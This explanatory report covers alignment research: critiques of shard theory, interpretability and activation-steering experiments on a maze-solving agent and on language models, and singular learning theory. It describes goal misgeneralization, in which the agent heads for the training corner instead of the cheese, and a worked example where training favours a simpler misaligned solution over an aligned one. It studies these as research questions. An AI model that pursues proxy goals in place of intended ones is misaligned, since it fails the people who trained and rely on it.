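Whether the claims are true matters more for alignment than whether they are new, but the reviewer was right to criticize the vocabulary. A reader who searches for "shards" won't find the relevant neuroscience, and a neuroscientist may not realize that a post about shards concerns her subject. The reviewer thought the forum made this worse because writers there could earn more credit for renaming an idea than for citing the people who already had it.

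### The missing definition

In *Shard Theory in Nine Theses*, Chan tried to state the theory briefly enough that machine learning researchers could argue with it. Soares rejected the theory but gave Chan $3,000 for the post because he valued clear summaries of research agendas. Soares said he might give between $1,000 and $10,000 for others he liked.

| Thesis | Chan's verdict |
|---|---|
| 1. Agents consist of shards. | Agents need more detailed models than "rational maximizer", but shards may be the wrong unit. |
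| 2. Shards care about concepts in the agent's world model. | Smart agents do have world models. |
| 3. Shards bid for plans in ways that reinforcement has shaped. | Processes like reinforcement do shape agents, but it is unclear how to identify a shard. |
| 4. Reward is a poor guide to what an agent optimizes. | It isn't always the target, but it is a decent first approximation. |
| 5. Shards that plan will take control. | Agents should become more coherent, perhaps by shards merging rather than fighting. |
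| 6. Values depend heavily on the path of training and little on the network's architecture. | The path matters somewhat. He is confused about architecture. |
| 7. Developers can reliably shape an agent's final values through its rewards. | Possible in principle, but probably difficult. |
| 8. Goal misgeneralization need not be a separate problem. | He sympathizes, but still finds the inner/outer division useful. |
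| 9. The theory describes human values well. | He leaves this to experts, but it doesn't fit his own experience well. |

Chan gives a toy model of the fifth thesis. Each shard has a score, and the softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities that the agent will follow each shard's advice. If one shard plans and another only reacts, and both start at zero, the agent follows each half the time. If the planning shard then steers the agent away from situations that trigger the reactive one, only the planning shard's score rises. Once it reaches 3, the agent follows the reactive shard 1 / (1 + e³) of the time, or about 5%.

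His doubts about the sixth and seventh theses come from small networks that learn to add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 is 2. These networks represent numbers as waves of different frequencies. One small transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models, used three to five main frequencies, while a simpler type of network of similar size used up to 50. The transformer's choice of frequencies also seemed to change with its random starting weights, even with the same training data. Arithmetic is very different from values, but if such a small network is hard to predict, a precise recipe for an AI's values may be hard to find.

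Chan mainly asked for a working definition. The theory didn't explain how to find a shard in a network, how much weight each shard has or how their bids combine into an action. He still thought the team deserved praise, and its ambition mattered more to him than any of his reservations.

Lang wrote his summary as a member of the MATS programme's winter 2022 group, and he deliberately didn't read Chan's beforehand. His post discusses ten main claims, six of which don't mention shards. He agreed with two, tentatively agreed with two more and took no position on the other six. He fully accepted that the whole training process, not just the reward function, determines how an agent behaves. He was less sure about most of the claims that involve shards.

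Lang also found a problem with defining a shard as a set of computations that helped an agent get reward in the past. Credit assignment may also strengthen a useless action, such as a baby's stray kick, which then affects behaviour without belonging to any shard. So "shard" names only some of the things that training strengthens, and Lang couldn't see what testable prediction followed from the name. Another critic complained that shard theory wasn't a hypothesis and merely restated the common assumption that neural networks are collections of rules of thumb.

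A defender replied that people could test the theory by testing its assumptions. It would fail, for example, if the brain turned out not to use reinforcement learning. That fairly tests the account of human values but does little to test the theory's claims about AI systems, which developers train with reinforcement learning by design. The theory did make some predictions that could be proved wrong. Turner later recalled that a basic reinforcement learning result in early 2023 was the opposite of what the theory predicted, which made him wonder whether all of it was mistaken. But according to Lang, Turner also said that calling it a "theory" might have been an error.

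Chan and Lang independently concluded that the central term needed a better definition, which gives the criticism some weight. Lang still thought the theory could help people reason about training, and he knew of at least one person whose views on alignment had improved greatly after reading Turner's post on reward. Chan suggested looking for shards inside small trained agents such as those Langosco and colleagues had studied, though one reader wasn't sure interpretability was good enough yet.

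## From shard theory to activation steering, 2023

In early 2023, Turner and the researchers he was mentoring at MATS looked for shards inside one of the agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in a maze. Turner proposed the project partly because he agreed with critics that shard theory needed more precision. A small network suits this purpose because researchers can record every number it computes, change any of them and see what happens.

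The cheese had always been near the top-right corner in training, so shard theory suggested that the agent would have at least two shards, one for the cheese and one for the corner. Each should be strongest in situations like those where it had led to reward.

### The network and the forecasts

The network has 3.5 million weights and 15 convolutional layers. Each convolutional layer is a stage of computation that applies the same small filters to every part of an image, so it can detect cheese anywhere in the maze. The agent, a mouse, sees the whole maze as a picture 64 pixels square and has no memory. It starts at the bottom left, and at each step it moves in one of four directions or stays put. Only one direct route joins any two squares.

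Langosco and colleagues trained fifteen such networks, each on 100,000 mazes. In the first network's mazes, the cheese was always in the top-right square. In the second's, it was somewhere in the top-right 2 × 2 squares, and so on up to 15 × 15. Turner's team mostly studied the fifth network.

In *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* (2023), Turner, who posts on the forum as TurnTrout, asked readers to assign probabilities to possible findings before they saw the team's results. He wanted to stop people, including his own team, from thinking afterwards that they had expected the results all along. He also promised to publish the results even if they were unimpressive.

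One question was whether the network had a single objective, several goals that depended on context, or something weirder. Of the five readers of TurnTrout's post who gave figures, four put the chance of a single objective at 10% or less, and the fifth put it at 80%. Three of those four thought something weirder was most likely and only one favoured several contextual goals, so people could evidently doubt the single objective without accepting shard theory.

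Readers also doubted that the team could send the mouse to a range of chosen squares, in at least three-quarters of mazes, by changing at most 0.01% of the activations. Their estimates of the probability ranged from 1% to 40%.

### Cheese or corner

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) analysed 5,239 mazes that contain a "decision square", where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. They chose these mazes because when the cheese lies on the way to the corner, the mouse's route doesn't reveal which of the two it was heading for. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always predicting cheese would be correct that often.

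The researchers raised this to 82.4% with logistic regression, which multiplies each feature of a maze by a weight and converts the sum into a probability. They used three features: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square, the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and the straight-line distance between those two points. The larger any of these was, the less likely the mouse was to get the cheese.

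The second feature is unsurprising, since a long walk delays the reward. The third is odd, because walls can make the walk long even when the straight-line distance is short, and an agent whose only goal was to reach the cheese quickly would ignore straight-line distance and count steps. Turner had proposed testing for this effect before the project began, because under shard theory, seeing cheese nearby might activate a cheese shard. The evidence for the effect is fairly weak, though. Dropping the feature lowers the accuracy only from 82.4% to 81.7%. When the researchers repeated the analysis on 13 of the networks, the feature's weight had the expected sign in nine, was zero in three and had the opposite sign in one.

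The distance from the cheese to the corner matters much more, and without it the accuracy falls to 75.9%. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, the team's March 2023 post by Turner, Mini, Grietzer and others, gives the example of a maze where the mouse made a four-square detour for cheese near the corner. In another maze, where the cheese was further from the corner, it wouldn't make a two-square detour. This fits shard theory better, since the mouse had only received its reward near the corner.

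The March post originally listed a fourth feature, whose effect was the opposite of what the team had expected. A reader warned that the features overlapped so much that even the sign of a weight might be misleading. The team ran further checks, kept the other three features and concluded that the fourth was probably a statistical artefact.

The mouse sometimes goes to neither the cheese nor the corner. The researchers at first dismissed these cases as exceptions to a two-goal pattern. They later decided that the mouse's goals were richer than "get the cheese" and "go to the corner", although they couldn't describe the rest well.

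### Subtracting cheese

Turner's first idea for changing the mouse's behaviour was to find out what cheese adds to the network's activations and take it away. The team ran the network on two pictures of the same maze, one with cheese and one without, with the mouse at its starting square in both. About halfway through the network, they subtracted the second set of activations from the first. They called the result the cheese vector:

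v = A(cheese) − A(no cheese)

As the mouse moved through the maze, the team subtracted v from the activations at the same layer on every step. This has to work at the starting square, because A(cheese) − v equals A(no cheese) there. The algebra doesn't guarantee a sensible result at other squares, but across 100 mazes, the subtraction greatly reduced the probability that the mouse would turn towards the cheese at the decision square. When the team added random numbers of similar size instead, the mouse's behaviour became incoherent.

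A teammate pointed out that if this method was any good, the maze should have more than one such vector. Turner had already failed to find others in January. He decided that he would be much more pessimistic if he failed again after a day's work. He thought for five minutes and gave his first idea a 30% chance of working, and it worked.

The idea came from Grietzer's observation that the mouse is more attracted to the corner when a path leads all the way there. Turner opened such a path in a maze and subtracted the original maze's activations from those of the altered maze. Adding the resulting "top-right vector" drew the mouse towards the corner, and a vector from one maze often worked in another. When Turner added the top-right vector while subtracting the cheese vector, he got both effects. Adding a very large multiple of the top-right vector made the mouse's behaviour incoherent.

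Turner also tried the cheese vector on the other fourteen networks. He had predicted with 80% confidence that it would work on at least seven. It worked on almost all of those whose mouse goes out of its way for cheese, with one unclear case. Puzzlingly, adding the cheese vector to the main network didn't make the mouse more drawn to cheese, and subtracting the top-right vector didn't make it avoid the corner.

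### Moving the mouse with one number

The layer the team edited has 32,768 activations, arranged in 128 channels. Each channel is a 16 × 16 grid that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. Grietzer looked through the channels and noticed that channel 55 had positive values where the cheese was and negative values elsewhere. The team eventually found eleven channels that tracked the cheese this way.

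To test whether these channels carried the cheese's location, Mini and colleagues replaced their activations with those from a different maze. The swap changed the mouse's most likely move at the decision square in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the second maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. If the channels carried only the cheese's location, the second figure should have been close to zero, so they probably carry other information too.

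The researchers then chose a square and set a single activation in channel 55, at the matching point on the grid, to +5.5. The mouse often went to that square and ignored the real cheese.

The edit worked less well the further a square was from the route between the bottom left and the top right. One reader of the predictions post had been 75% confident that the team could not easily send the mouse to the top left or bottom right of very large mazes at least a third of the time. Turner had not measured the success rates, but he roughly guessed that editing about eleven activations worked 50% of the time for the top left and 14% for the bottom right.

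In the paper, Mini and colleagues calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct move at each step of the direct route to a target. In 13 × 13 mazes with the cheese removed, this averaged 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels. These are per-step averages, not success rates. A mouse with a probability of 0.647 at every step would complete a ten-step route without a mistake only about 1.3% of the time (0.647^10), although it might still arrive after a detour. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must track cheese in other ways that the team had not found.

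### Goals or perception

The team described channel 55 as part of the mouse's motivation to seek cheese. A reader of the March post asked why the channel wasn't simply the mouse's belief about where the cheese was. Moving a restaurant's sign can send hungry people to the wrong door without changing what they want.

Turner replied that any motivation must consist of simple computations that don't look like motivation by themselves. He used "cheese-seeking motivation" to mean whatever part of the network draws the mouse to a place that normally contains cheese, a definition that includes channel 55. The reader answered that editing beliefs would be a poor way to control a cleverer agent, because nobody could reliably predict which plans it would base on a false belief. Turner agreed and said he was more interested in how motivation works than in this kind of control.

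Much of the evidence favours the reader's interpretation of the edits. Grietzer himself suggested that subtracting the cheese vector blinds the mouse to cheese at one location. In some mazes the subtraction has exactly the same effect as hiding the cheese. The vector works in another maze only if the cheese there is within about two squares of its original position, which fits the meaning "cheese here" much better than "wanting cheese". Blindness would also explain the puzzling gap, since a mouse that can already see the cheese gains nothing from a second signal that it is there. A reader explained the top-right vector similarly, as an illusion that a path leads to the corner.

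This explanation is incomplete. In a few mazes, subtracting the vector and hiding the cheese lead to different behaviour. With the sixth network, adding the cheese vector did draw the mouse more strongly to the cheese in the one maze that Turner describes.

Perception also can't account for the mouse's choices in unedited mazes. Channel 55 marks the cheese wherever it is in the maze, yet the mouse often ignores it. When Mini and colleagues copied in activations from a maze with cheese far from the corner, the mouse ignored this imaginary cheese too. The network has the cheese's location in these cases, but how much that information affects the mouse depends on the situation.

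A single objective could produce this behaviour if it traded cheese off against position. One reader imagined a mouse that scores each square by how far up and to the right it is, with a bonus of 10 for cheese. A fixed bonus doesn't explain why the mouse makes longer detours for cheese near the corner. A more complicated formula could, but a complicated enough formula can fit any behaviour. It is simpler to describe the mouse as having several goals that depend on context, even though the edits probably changed what it perceived rather than its goals.

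### From mazes to GPT-2-XL

In January, after seeing the cheese vector work in only a few mazes, Turner gave a 60% chance that a similar method could quickly change a language model's values. He lowered this to 35% on 4 March, after other vectors had failed in the maze, and raised it to 65% five days later. On 13 May the team published a post about steering GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-weight language model that OpenAI had released in 2019.

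A paper followed in August, and its later versions include experiments on newer models. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, call the method Activation Addition. It has five steps:

1. Choose two prompts that differ in the property of interest, such as "Love" and "Hate". Pad the shorter one so that both have the same number of tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
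2. Run the model on each prompt and record the activations that enter a chosen layer.
3. Subtract the second set from the first to get a steering vector.
4. Multiply the steering vector by a number c, which sets the strength.
5. Run the model on the user's prompt, add the scaled vector to the activations at the same layer, and let the model finish its computation.

The new activations are h′ = h + c(h₊ − h₋), where h₊ and h₋ come from the two chosen prompts and h comes from the user's prompt. The team usually added the vector only at the beginning of the user's prompt. The vector can still affect everything the model writes, because a language model uses earlier tokens when it processes later ones.

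GPT-2-XL has 1,600 activations per token at each layer, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose "Love" produces (2, 1) and "Hate" produces (−1, 1.5). The difference is (3, −0.5), and multiplying it by the coefficient c = 2 gives (6, −1). If the user's prompt produces (−2, 4), steering adds the scaled vector to get (4, 3).

Now suppose that later layers halve the first number to get the score for a friendly reply, and that a hostile reply always scores 0. The softmax formula gives the friendly reply a probability of 1 / (1 + e¹), or about 27%, before steering and 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or about 88%, after it. Steering also has an unintended effect, changing the second number from 4 to 3. If that number represented the topic of the sentence, a larger c would make the reply friendlier but might also make it go off topic.

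In one real example, the model continued the prompt "I hate you because" with an insult when it was not steered. With the "Love" minus "Hate" vector, it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever." The researchers had tried various pairs of prompts to find ones that worked, and they printed the most compelling of three attempts. Such examples show that the method can work, but only the paper's larger tests indicate how well it works.

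### Tests and costs

For the first of these tests, Turner and colleagues made a wedding vector by subtracting the activations for a blank space from those for "weddings". They measured GPT-2-XL's perplexity on sentences from 300,000 web documents, half of them related to weddings. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. A model that gives each word in the text a probability of 1 in 20 has a perplexity of 20. The vector lowered perplexity on sentences about weddings and made little difference to the rest.

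Adding the vector at the best layer made more than 90% of GPT-2-XL's completions contain wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without it. Steering the model towards other topics was harder. With c = 2, most single-word vectors, but not the one for "art", made its text relevant to the chosen topic 5–20% more often, as judged by another language model.

The researchers also tried to make two newer models, OPT and LLaMA-3, less toxic, and to make them continue film reviews with the opposite sentiment. The table gives their results. Disfluency is the perplexity of the new text, measured by a separate model, so a higher number usually means stranger writing.

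| Test | Model | Unsteered | Steered | Disfluency, unsteered → steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (lower is better) | OPT | 0.134 | 0.112 | 8.9 → 13.8 |
| Toxicity (lower is better) | LLaMA-3 | 0.114 | 0.108 | 6.3 → 6.7 |
| Negative review made positive | OPT | 0.445 | 0.564 | 9.38 → 20.95 |
| Negative review made positive | LLaMA-3 | 0.417 | 0.669 | 6.09 → 15.2 |
| Positive review made negative | OPT | 0.175 | 0.432 | 8.95 → 24.2 |
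| Positive review made negative | LLaMA-3 | 0.138 | 0.268 | 5.8 → 8.6 |

Steering changed sentiment much more than toxicity, and it usually made the writing noticeably worse. The text also became less relevant to the prompt in all six cases.

Turner and colleagues' claim to the best results to date for turning negative reviews positive depends on a comparison between different models. Their method, Activation Addition, scored 0.669 on LLaMA-3, while the strongest rival scored 0.624 on the older OPT. On OPT, Activation Addition scored only 0.564. But its text was far more fluent than the rival's, with a disfluency of about 21 compared with 67.

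Activation Addition also did better than written instructions in these tests, but the instructions were a weak baseline because they raised OPT's toxicity from 0.134 to 0.200 and made its writing much less fluent.

The researchers tested whether steering damaged general knowledge by adding the wedding vector while a model completed 29,774 factual sentences. The model gave the right answers almost as often as before. This suggests that one mild vector does little damage to factual recall, but the team did not test the effect on reasoning. Users also have to choose the vector's strength and the layer where it is added, and they need access to the model's activations, which companies selling model access generally don't provide.

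### What was new

By 2023, researchers had been doing arithmetic on networks' internal representations for a decade. Word2vec, a 2013 system that represents words as vectors, could solve analogies by addition and subtraction, so that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" came out close to "queen". By 2016, others had added smiles to computer-generated faces by moving activations in a particular direction. The Plug-and-Play Language Model, a 2020 method, used a separate classifier to adjust a language model's activations as it generated text.

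The closest precedent was *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (2022), by Subramani, Suresh and Peters. They used gradient descent to find a vector that made a model produce a particular sentence almost perfectly. They also changed the style of sentences by adding differences between such vectors, so the subtraction had a precedent too. But each vector required a new search.

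Activation Addition replaced this search with two ordinary runs of the model and a subtraction. It needs no training and only one pair of prompts, so a person can test an idea in minutes. Another group independently developed a similar technique in 2023, Inference-Time Intervention, which makes models more truthful but needs dozens of examples.

### The evidence for shards

A commenter on the March post couldn't see how the results related to shard theory. Turner replied that, under the theory, agents should have several goals that depend on context, and past rewards should predict which goal is active. He also said he wouldn't have attempted the project without the theory. The mouse's choices somewhat support both predictions, especially its greater tendency to pursue cheese when the cheese is near the corner.

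Turner argued that the results refuted extremely confident versions of the view that training selects goals that maximize reward. The mouse had learned to go to the corner, even though doing so doesn't earn the full reward when the cheese could be in any of 25 squares there. Another reader doubted that anyone held such an extreme view.

The evidence also comes from one task and one kind of network, and the mixture of goals may result from how the network was trained. The first network, trained with cheese that never moved, simply goes to the corner. One reader expected that slightly better training would produce a mouse that goes only for the cheese. Turner doubted that most slight changes to the training would do this.

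The GPT-2-XL results provide much less evidence about shards. Turner and colleagues speculate that steering changes a model's current mixture of goals, but a vector that makes a model write about weddings could just as well be changing only the topic. The method only requires that a network represent some properties as roughly consistent directions in its activations, which could be true whether or not the network has shards. GPT-2-XL also learned by predicting text, without reinforcement learning, so experiments on it can't test shard theory's account of reward.

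## The mathematics of singular learning theory

Activation steering changes a network after training. Singular learning theory (SLT) is about training itself, in which many settings of the weights fit the training data equally well and learning has to end up at one of them. Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI safety* that large networks can fit even data with random labels, so a good fit doesn't explain why trained networks usually do well on new examples.

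Sumio Watanabe has been developing SLT for more than two decades. His theorems concern Bayesian learning, but developers train neural networks with gradient descent. Applying the theorems to gradient descent takes further assumptions, and most of these remain unproved for real networks.

### Bayesian learning

Gradient descent produces a single setting of the weights, while Bayesian learning assigns a probability to every possible setting. It starts from a prior, which gives the probability of each setting before any data arrives. It multiplies each setting's prior probability by the probability of the data under that setting, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. These new probabilities form the posterior.

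Suppose a coin's probability of heads is 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, and all three values are equally plausible at first. After seven heads in ten tosses, the posterior probability is about 68% for 0.7, 30% for 0.5 and 2% for 0.3.

The same rule applies to a network with weights w:

posterior(w) ∝ prior(w) × e^(−nL(w))

Here n is the number of training examples and L(w) is the average loss. The loss on one example is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer. A small difference in average loss has a larger effect as n grows. If one setting's average loss is 0.01 higher than another's, its weight relative to the other is e^(−1), or 37%, after 100 examples and e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000, after 1,000 examples.

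A region of similar settings can have a high total probability even if none of them fits best, just as a town of ordinary earners can have more money than one millionaire. The free energy F measures this total on a logarithmic scale:

F = −log ∫ prior(w) e^(−nL(w)) dw

The integral adds up the weights of all the settings, and a lower F means a higher total. In the coin example, the three coins give the observed tosses an average probability of 0.00109, so F = −log 0.00109 ≈ 6.82. The 70% coin alone would give 6.11. The extra 0.71 comes from not knowing beforehand which coin it was.

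### Where the bell curve fails

*Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei and colleagues, 2020) calls a model regular if it meets two conditions. Different weights must always give different predictions, and the predictions must be sensitive to small changes in the weights in every direction, as measured by the Fisher information matrix. A model that fails either condition is singular.

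Fitting a straight line to points on a graph is normally a regular problem. Any change to the slope or the height of the line changes its predictions, so the loss around the best fit is shaped like a bowl. The posterior is then close to a bell curve, and its width shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. With d parameters, the volume under the bell shrinks in proportion to n^(−d/2). Taking minus the logarithm gives the penalty in the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a standard formula for comparing models:

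F ≈ nL + (d/2) log n

If a network multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, and the correct output is six times the input, the weights (2, 3), (1, 6) and (12, 0.5) all give the correct output. The best weights form a curve along which the loss is constant. A bell curve needs a finite width in every direction, but the data don't limit its width along the curve of best weights.

Larger networks have many such directions. A common type of unit, the ReLU, passes positive numbers on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Doubling the weights and bias that feed into a ReLU and halving the weights that lead out of it leaves the network's output exactly the same. If the outgoing weights are all zero, the incoming ones can take any value without affecting the output.

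Using the BIC anyway leads to absurd results. Suppose a network with a million weights learns to sort 60,000 pictures into ten categories. Its penalty is 500,000 × log 60,000, or about 5.5 million. Guessing evenly among the categories has a loss of log 10, or about 2.3, per picture, or only about 138,000 in total. Guessing would therefore score better under the BIC than a network that got every picture right. According to Murfet and colleagues, rejecting deep networks on these grounds is a serious mathematical error, because the BIC's derivation only works for regular models.

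### Watanabe's free energy formula

Watanabe's formula covers singular models as well:

F = nL + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded term

- n is the number of training examples.
- L is the average training loss at the best setting of the weights.
- λ, the learning coefficient, is a positive number that measures the model's effective complexity.
- m, the multiplicity, is a whole number between 1 and d.
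- The bounded term varies with the data but doesn't keep growing as n increases.

In a regular model, λ = d/2 and m = 1, which gives the BIC formula. *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* (2024) confirms that in regular cases the free energy and the BIC differ only by a term of constant order. In a singular model that can represent the true distribution exactly, λ is at most d/2 and may be far smaller. Murfet and colleagues therefore treat 2λ as the effective number of parameters, though it need not be a whole number.

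When n rises from 1,000 to 1,000,000, nL becomes about a thousand times larger, while log n doubles from 6.9 to 13.8 and log log n rises from 1.9 to 2.6. Complexity can therefore matter more than fit at smaller n, but fit matters most once n is large enough.

The theorem requires the loss to be analytic, which means that a power series describes it exactly near every point. It also requires all the best settings to make the same predictions, and it limits how much the loss can vary between examples. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) say in *The Local Learning Coefficient* that it is unclear whether real data meet the last two conditions. A ReLU's sharp corner at zero can also make the loss non-analytic at some settings.

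Watanabe also proved that λ controls how well Bayesian learning predicts new data. The expected error, measured as the gap between the predicted and true probabilities, is about λ/n. With 10,000 examples, it is 0.001 if λ = 10 and 0.01 if λ = 100. This result holds for predictions averaged over the whole posterior, but developers usually deploy a single setting of the weights. Murfet and colleagues explain that for the best-fitting setting, a different number replaces λ, and that this number is generally larger in singular models.

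### The learning coefficient as a volume

The learning coefficient has a geometric meaning. Let V(ε) be the volume of all the settings whose loss is within a tolerance ε of the lowest possible. As ε shrinks towards zero, the volume follows the rule

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

where c is a constant. A small λ means that the volume shrinks slowly, so a lot of settings are nearly optimal.

This volume also explains the formula for the free energy. With n examples, a setting whose excess loss is 1/n has its weight multiplied by e^(−n × 1/n) = e^(−1), or about 0.37, while settings with much more excess loss hardly count. The posterior therefore covers roughly the volume V(1/n). Minus the logarithm of that volume is λ log n − (m − 1) log log n, plus a constant.

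For example, suppose a model has two weights, each between −1 and 1, and an excess loss of w₁² + w₂². The weight settings with an excess loss of at most ε form a disc of radius √ε and area πε. The area is proportional to ε¹ with no logarithmic factor, so λ = 1 and m = 1. The model is regular with d = 2, so λ equals d/2, as expected.

Now let the excess loss be w₁²w₂². The tiny network from earlier has a loss of this kind, apart from a constant factor, if the right answer is always zero. It is enough for either weight to be zero, so the best settings form a cross made of the two axes. The condition w₁²w₂² ≤ ε means that the product of the weights, ignoring signs, is at most √ε. In the quarter of the square where both are positive, w₂ can be anything up to 1 while w₁ is below √ε, and after that it can go up to √ε/w₁. Adding up these lengths gives √ε + √ε log(1/√ε), and all four quarters together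 give

V(ε) = 4√ε + 2√ε log(1/ε)

For small ε the second part is larger. It contains ε^(1/2) and one power of the logarithm, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

| Tolerance ε | Area for w₁² + w₂² | Area for w₁²w₂² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0314 | 1.32 |
| 0.0001 | 0.000314 | 0.224 |
| 0.000001 | 0.00000314 | 0.0316 |

At the smallest tolerance, the cross has about 10,000 times as much nearly optimal area as the disc, although both models have two weights. With 1,000 examples, the complexity terms come to log 1,000, or 6.9, for the disc and 0.5 × 6.9 − log 6.9, or about 1.5, for the cross.

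The logarithm comes from the point where the arms of the cross meet. If the excess loss were just w₁², w₂ would have no effect and the best settings would form a single line. The strip of nearly optimal settings around it would have an area of 4√ε, so λ would still be 1/2 but m would be 1.

A general method for finding λ uses Heisuke Hironaka's 1964 proof that changes of coordinates can turn any analytic loss of this kind, piece by piece, into a product of even powers, u₁^(2k₁) × u₂^(2k₂) and so on. The new coordinates also rescale volumes by a factor that includes each coordinate raised to some power h. Each coordinate that appears in the loss gives a value of (h + 1)/(2k). λ is the smallest of these values across all pieces, and m is the largest number of coordinates that share it in any one piece.

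The loss w₁²w₂² is already in this form. Both coordinates have k = 1 and h = 0, so each gives 1/2. For w₁² + w₂², substituting w₁ = u and w₂ = uv gives u²(1 + v²). The factor 1 + v² is never zero, so it can be ignored. The substitution multiplies areas by |u|, so h = 1 and λ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1, as before. In an example from Lau and colleagues, the loss w₁²w₂⁴ gives λ = 1/4.

Mathematicians have worked out λ for several fairly simple models, but not for large language models. Researchers estimate it for larger networks by sampling weights near a trained solution, which gives the local learning coefficient (LLC).

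A low λ is related to the older idea that networks generalize well when training ends in a flat part of the loss landscape. People often measure flatness by curvature, but curvature is less important here. Making the bowl 100 times steeper reduces the nearly optimal area by a factor of 100 at every small tolerance. This adds log 100, or about 4.6, to the free energy regardless of n, whereas the effect of λ grows with n. Curvature can also be misleading, because doubling the weights into a ReLU and halving those out of it can change the curvature but changes neither the function the network computes nor the learning coefficient.

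### A change of phase

The formula also applies to separate regions of one network's weights, each with its own loss and learning coefficient. Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.110 and λ = 10, and solution B has a loss of 0.100 and λ = 100. B fits better, but A is simpler. Ignoring the smaller terms, the difference in free energy is

F(A) − F(B) = 0.010n − 90 log n

A has the lower free energy, and so the higher posterior probability, as long as n/log n is below 90/0.010 = 9,000, which holds until n reaches about 104,000.

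| Examples n | F for A | F for B |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,192 | 1,921 |
| 104,000 | 11,555.5 | 11,555.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 110,138 | 101,382 |

The switch is abrupt. Near the crossover, each extra example changes the difference by about 0.009, so 1,000 examples later the odds in favour of B are about 9,000 to 1. Researchers call this a phase transition, by analogy with water freezing within a narrow range of temperatures. The terms left out would move the crossover a little. For instance, adding 10 to B's free energy would delay it by about 1,100 examples.

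If two solutions have exactly the same loss, the odds in favour of the simpler one keep growing with the number of examples, n. These odds are roughly n raised to the power of the difference in λ. If the values of λ are 10 and 12, the odds after 1,000 examples are about 1,000², or a million to one.

### From data to values

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, argue that most current alignment methods work by changing the data a model learns from, for example by adding demonstrations of good behaviour. The data determine the loss landscape, meaning the loss at every setting of the weights. The shape of that landscape affects which internal structures the model learns, and those structures determine how it behaves in new situations. If researchers understood each of these links, they could choose data that lead to the structures they want, instead of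 relying on tests of a finished model that may behave differently elsewhere.

In their example, the simpler solution is misaligned and the more complex one is aligned. A full account of what people value has many exceptions and fine distinctions, while a shortcut may satisfy nearly all the training examples. With too little data, Bayesian learning would favour the shortcut even though the aligned solution fits better. For A and B, adding examples on which A does badly could help. If these examples doubled the gap in loss to 0.020 and left λ unchanged, learning would switch to B at about 48,600 examples instead of 104,000.

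In CoinRun, going right and getting the coin fitted the training levels equally well, so more levels of the same kind wouldn't have helped. Moving the coin in some levels gives the two rules different losses. But the free energy formula as given here doesn't cover reinforcement learning, so it can't explain the CoinRun result. Levine proposes a simpler version in which a network learns to move along a line by imitating a player who always gets the coin. Predicting which rule the network will learn is an open problem, even when the network is only two units wide.

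The simpler solution can be the better one. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also describe small transformers that learned to solve regression problems from examples in their input. These networks first approached a general solution, but with more training they moved to a less general one that relied on memorized cases and had a higher estimated λ.

Simplicity in this sense also depends on the network. Lau and colleagues describe a model with one weight, w, between 0 and 1, whose output mixes two functions. The identity function, which returns its input unchanged, has a share of w⁸, and a random lookup table has the rest. A person would call the identity function simpler. But if the excess loss is the square of the wrong function's share, then at a tolerance of one in a million, 42% of the possible weights are close enough to the lookup table and only about 0.01% are close enough to the identity.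 The learning coefficient is 1/16 for the table and 1/2 for the identity, so Bayesian learning would favour the table if both fitted equally well. The example is artificial, and Lau and colleagues suspect that real networks behave more sensibly. Still, a low λ does not guarantee that people would find a solution simple, or that the solution is good.

### Theorems and conjectures

| Step | Status |
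|---|---|
| The free energy formula | Theorem about Bayesian learning, under Watanabe's conditions |
| Bayesian predictions have an expected error of about λ/n | Theorem, under similar conditions |
| With enough data, the posterior favours the lowest λ among equally good solutions | Consequence of the formula |
| The posterior switches from A to B at a particular n | Approximation that assumes the formula is already accurate at that n |
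| Gradient descent also moves from simpler to more complex solutions | Conjecture with some experimental support |
| Developers can use λ to choose data that produce an aligned model | Hope that depends on the conjecture and on further research |

The formula describes what happens as n grows without limit, so it might be inaccurate at the finite n where a switch occurs. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, tested this on a tiny network that squeezes six numbers into two and reconstructs them. Some of its solutions look like regular polygons when plotted. The pentagon has λ = 7, and the hexagon has λ = 8.5 and a lower loss. The formula predicted that the posterior would switch from pentagon to hexagon at about 600 examples, and the researchers saw it switch between 600 and 700.

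Chen and colleagues did not see the same switch when they trained the network by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each gradient step from a small random batch of examples. A posterior can shift its probability between distant regions, but SGD has to pass through the weights in between, where the loss may be high. They therefore conjecture only that when SGD does jump between solutions, the posterior has a matching transition. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) still described the link between the Bayesian theory and SGD as conjectural.

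Random batches make SGD's steps noisy, and *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) lists conditions under which this noise makes SGD behave approximately like sampling from a version of the posterior. The steps and batches must be small, and the noise must vary slowly across weight space and be equally strong in every direction. Singular networks seem likely to break the last condition. If moving the weights in some direction doesn't change the network's output, every batch gives a gradient of zero in that direction, so there is no noise there. Without any noise, gradient descent can stay stuck in a local minimum forever. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) points out that this can't happen to the Bayesian posterior.

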